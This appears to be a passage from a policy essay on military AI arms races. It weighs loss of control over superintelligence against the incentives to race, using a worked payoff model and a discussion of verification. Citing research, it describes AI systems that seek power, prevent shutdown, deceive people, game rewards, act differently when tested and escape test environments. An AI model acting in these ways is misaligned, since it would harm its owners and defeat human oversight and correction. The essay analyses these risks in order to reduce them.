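Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made an early version of the argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. He accepted that the American military had good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but warned that having it would not guarantee safety. He expected complex and opaque technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and unintended effects.

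The potential harm is greater with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state endangers every state if it loses control of its AI while rushing to gain superiority. They write that this could happen if armed forces and companies came to depend on automation so heavily that people no longer made the important decisions, if someone deliberately released a dangerous system, or if AI systems that do AI research improved faster than anyone could check them.

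To illustrate the last possibility, they imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a country that started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why such a system might harm its owner. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so a system may act differently once people rely on it. Gaining power and resources and preventing anyone from switching it off would help it achieve almost any goal, so it could harm its owner without being hostile. The paper adds loss of control to two older dangers of an arms race, being overtaken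 and starting a war. It concludes that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence.

A calculation of a first strike's value should count this danger as self-harm. The owner might even be harmed first. Smoke from a nuclear attack on another continent would have to cross an ocean to reach the attacker, but an AI system would start out on its owner's computers, with whatever access the owner had given it.

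Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect fear of self-harm to be enough to restrain states. They think officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. They therefore expect states to threaten any rival that makes a bid for dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Like Weinberger, who would not rely on Soviet leaders' fear of nuclear winter, they want states to face a threat from their rivals as well. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, though clear signs of runaway progress might change that.

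Weapon designers have considered a danger of this kind before. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. Calculations put the risk lower, and the test went ahead. The scientists could calculate this risk because they understood the relevant physics. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a particular AI system will escape control, so a similar limit would be much harder to apply.

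Seth Baum, who proposed the limit of about 50 nuclear weapons, and three colleagues studied biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids for lessons that could apply to AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, summarises the lessons in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*. Asteroids are the encouraging case, because policymakers learned to take them seriously even though people used to laugh at the subject. But Baum and his colleagues also found that a risk's extreme severity may not be enough to make people act. Incentives influence how people see a risk, especially when its size is uncertain, and success often depends on winning over those who stand to lose. For military AI, that would include the officers and contractors who run the programmes.

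*Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 CISAC essay by the security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, compares AI with nuclear winter, but in a different sense. It responds to a statement in which hundreds of AI experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack thought that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encouraged all-or-nothing thinking. They considered AI more like a nuclear winter because it disrupts systems that the whole world relies on, through complex chains of effects that are hard to predict. Their examples were disinformation, polarising social media algorithms, and mass-produced fake images and recordings.

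Their comparison implies some self-harm, since a country that spreads fake material around the world uses the same internet as everyone else. But they did not argue that AI would ruin the country that used it first. Damage that builds up gradually, and that nobody can trace to one decision, gives a defence ministry little reason to give up a particular system.

### Where AI differs from nuclear winter

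Warheads cause a nuclear winter only if someone fires many of them, but AI can do harm during development, as it did in the incidents of 2026. In principle, this should make restraint more attractive, because the owner takes the risk before gaining any military benefit.

A president who fears nuclear winter can decline to order an attack, but there may be no single decision a leader could refuse in order to prevent a loss of control over AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people handing authority to machines through a series of small decisions, each of which saves time or money and looks sensible at the time.

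A control failure also looks like a fault that engineers can repair, so officials will usually ask for a better version before they consider giving up the system, as the Army did with the Patriot, and this will often be the right decision.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that engineers cannot permanently solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. Researchers can define what it means for a current system to follow instructions and test whether it does. But steering a population of AI systems that keep changing is more like running a large institution, which can drift from its purpose. A fix that works on today's system might therefore be no help with the next one.

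An AI model has little military value unless someone runs it, whereas nuclear weapons can deter an enemy without being launched. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe Pentagon plans to spread AI through its whole workforce and to put commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Suspending systems like these would disrupt the department's daily work, and the disruption would grow as staff lost the skills to manage without them. Hendrycks and colleagues think an armed force might eventually be unable to remove its AI without leaving the country vulnerable.

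Daily use also gives officers more chances to notice that a system works badly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI-guided autonomous weapons may escalate a conflict unexpectedly, perform poorly in unfamiliar surroundings and weaken human oversight, and that these faults threaten military effectiveness. Armed forces may find this argument more persuasive than a warning about catastrophe, as Nixon's staff did with biological weapons.

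AI also covers many systems, only some of which may be dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Evidence against an autonomous hacking agent is no reason to switch off a program that sorts maintenance records, which is unlikely to escape anyone's control. A defense ministry could therefore accept every finding about loss of control and still value most of its AI as highly as before.

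This variety makes narrow restrictions easier to accept, because a government could give up a few dangerous systems and keep the rest. But armed forces may want the dangerous ones most. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because the warning signs that would trigger it, such as skill at hacking or the ability to operate without people, are abilities that militaries want.

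The evidence about AI could be much better in one respect than the evidence for nuclear winter. Climate scientists had to rely on models, but AI researchers can run an agent thousands of times, count how often it disobeys its operators, and let other laboratories repeat the work. Rendall and colleagues cite reports of systems that deceived people or knowingly broke rules to get a reward.

Such tests have their own weaknesses. Advanced systems can often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody could repeatedly test the later stages of self-improving AI at full scale without risking disaster. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success would make governments complacent about AI, as the absence of nuclear war has made them complacent about deterrence.

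### Racing when both sides share the risk

Even a government that accepts the danger has to consider what its rival will do. In an example with invented numbers, two countries are deciding whether to build a powerful military AI. A country that builds one alone gains an advantage worth 10. Each AI has the same independent probability, p, of escaping control. If either escapes, each country loses 100, and a second escape does no further harm.

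If the rival does not build, a country that builds has an expected payoff of 10 − 100p, which is positive only if p is below 10 per cent.

Now suppose the rival builds anyway. A country that abstains falls behind, which costs it 20, and it still suffers if the rival's system escapes. A country that builds restores parity, which is worth 0, but then either system might escape:

abstain: −20 − 100p

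build: −100 × (1 − (1 − p)²) = −100 × (2p − p²)

Building is better if 2p − p² is less than 0.2 + p, which simplifies to:

p(1 − p) < 0.2

The left-hand side is the probability that the country's own system escapes and the rival's does not. Building adds only this risk, because the disaster happens anyway if the rival's system escapes. Solving p² − p + 0.2 = 0 gives p = (1 − √0.2) ÷ 2, or about 28 per cent. A country that would accept at most a 10 per cent risk if it were building alone will therefore accept almost three times as much if it expects its rival to build.

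The equation has a second solution at about 72 per cent. Above that level, building a system is again the better choice, because the rival's system will probably cause the disaster whether or not the country builds its own.

The table gives each country's expected result at three levels of risk:

| Probability of escape | Neither builds | It builds alone | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
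| 5% | 0 | 5 | −25 | −9.75 |
| 15% | 0 | −5 | −35 | −27.75 |
| 30% | 0 | −20 | −50 | −51 |

If new evidence raised both governments' estimate of the risk from 5 to 15 per cent, the expected result of a race would fall from −9.75 to −27.75, making the AI much less valuable to each of them. But abstaining while the rival builds would be worse still, at −35, so neither government would change its plans.

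If falling behind is more than a quarter as bad as losing control, building is the better choice at every level of risk, because p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25. Officials who thought falling behind was that bad would not stop because of evidence about the probability alone. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war.

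The decision to stop building also depends on whom an escaped system would harm. If it harmed only its owner, a country whose rival was building would weigh an expected loss of 100p against a loss of 20, and would stop once p reached 20 per cent instead of 28. The claim that one state's loss of control endangers all states is therefore a strong argument for an agreement, but it weakens the case for holding back alone.

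In reality p would not stay fixed. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to raise it, because developers would have less time for safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead and then, if necessary, use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would treat safety as an important goal. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages countries to deploy immature systems sooner. Closely matched rivals also appear especially dangerous in the model.

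A government also has to judge correctly whether its rival is building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to get there before the United States. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, which a country committed to a race would not do. In the example, a country that wrongly assumed its rival was building would accept a risk of up to 28 per cent when its limit should have been 10 per cent. Its own project might then give the rival a reason to start one.

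### What a verified agreement would change

If neither country builds, both get 0, which is better than a race at any level of risk above zero. When the risk is between 10 and 28 per cent, each country would rather abstain as long as the other does. An agreement then only has to reassure each side that the other will abstain, because neither has a reason to cheat.

If the risk is below 10 per cent, a country gains by cheating as long as nobody notices. At 5 per cent, building in secret has an expected payoff of 5 if it goes undetected, but −9.75 if inspectors discover the project in time and the rival builds too. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 5 ÷ 14.75, or about a third. If both governments put the risk at only 1 per cent, inspectors would have to catch more than four out of five violations. Evidence of self-harm may therefore do more to help governments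 keep an agreement than to persuade one of them to stop alone.

Inspecting AI projects would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification toothless, because each side would keep working for fear that the other was working in secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors would struggle to find. They think joint research on safety might succeed even if limits on AI fail. In the example, such research would lower p for whichever country built first, though a lower p would also make building more attractive.

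### Evidence that could change a ministry's mind

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI on 9 January 2026, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech about the new policy three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its operators intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also described barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this approach measures success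 by how fast the department adopts AI, not by how reliable the technology is.

Hegseth's judgement could be correct, since in the example building is the better choice at a 15 per cent risk if the rival is building too. But he put no figure on either risk, so nobody can tell how much evidence it would take to reverse his judgement. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and some safety organisations have used claims of an arms race to justify lower safety standards for military AI.

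Armed forces also have reasons to discount bad news. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes several in the United States. People tend to notice evidence that confirms what they hope, a "can-do" culture encourages faith in technical solutions, and programme managers exaggerate to win funding. Anyone who reports a failure may have to convince people whose careers depend on the programme.

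*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) argues that governments often control dangerous technologies only after people come to fear an extreme outcome, citing nuclear arms control and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention is a weaker example than it seems, because American officials had expected little military benefit from biological weapons. The paper also reports that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. Both governments recognised the risks, but neither was ready to slow down, because each worried that restraint would give the other an advantage.

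A ministry would be more likely to act on a failure that researchers could repeat. It can blame a single accident on a careless crew or a badly designed test, but not if an agent breaks out of its test environment in 30 of 1,000 runs and other laboratories get similar results. Proving that a system is safe takes far more runs. After n independent runs without a failure, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate was below Compton's three in a million would take about a million failure-free runs, all in realistic conditions and with a system that did not detect that it was being tested.

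The evidence would also have to convince rivals, because a ministry that accepts it would still face any rival that rejects it and builds the system anyway. Fujimoto and Benz show how nuclear inspectors dealt with a similar problem. The SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and experts on both sides could check the results against objective standards. AI researchers have no equivalent way to detect that a system will become dangerous. Their methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

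Rival governments could each run an agreed experiment on their own models and exchange only the failure rates. Neither would have to reveal how its systems work, but each would have to trust the other's figures unless it could repeat the experiment. Hatz cites Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

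Finally, the danger would have to persist after engineers had tried to remove it. The incidents of 2026 do not meet this standard, since the developers tightened their safeguards and carried on. A ministry would find it harder to wait for the next version if the same failure returned after several repairs, appeared in systems from different developers and became more common as those systems grew more capable. The evidence would be most persuasive if engineers could prevent the failure only by removing the ability that made the system useful, such as acting faster than a person could approve its actions. The safe version would then be worth less to the armed forces, even to officers who thought a catastrophe unlikely.

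Ministries could decide in advance what failure rate would make them stop, as Compton did before the first atomic test. If a ministry considered its policy sound no matter how severe the danger turned out to be, as Weinberger did, it would have no reason to run the experiments.
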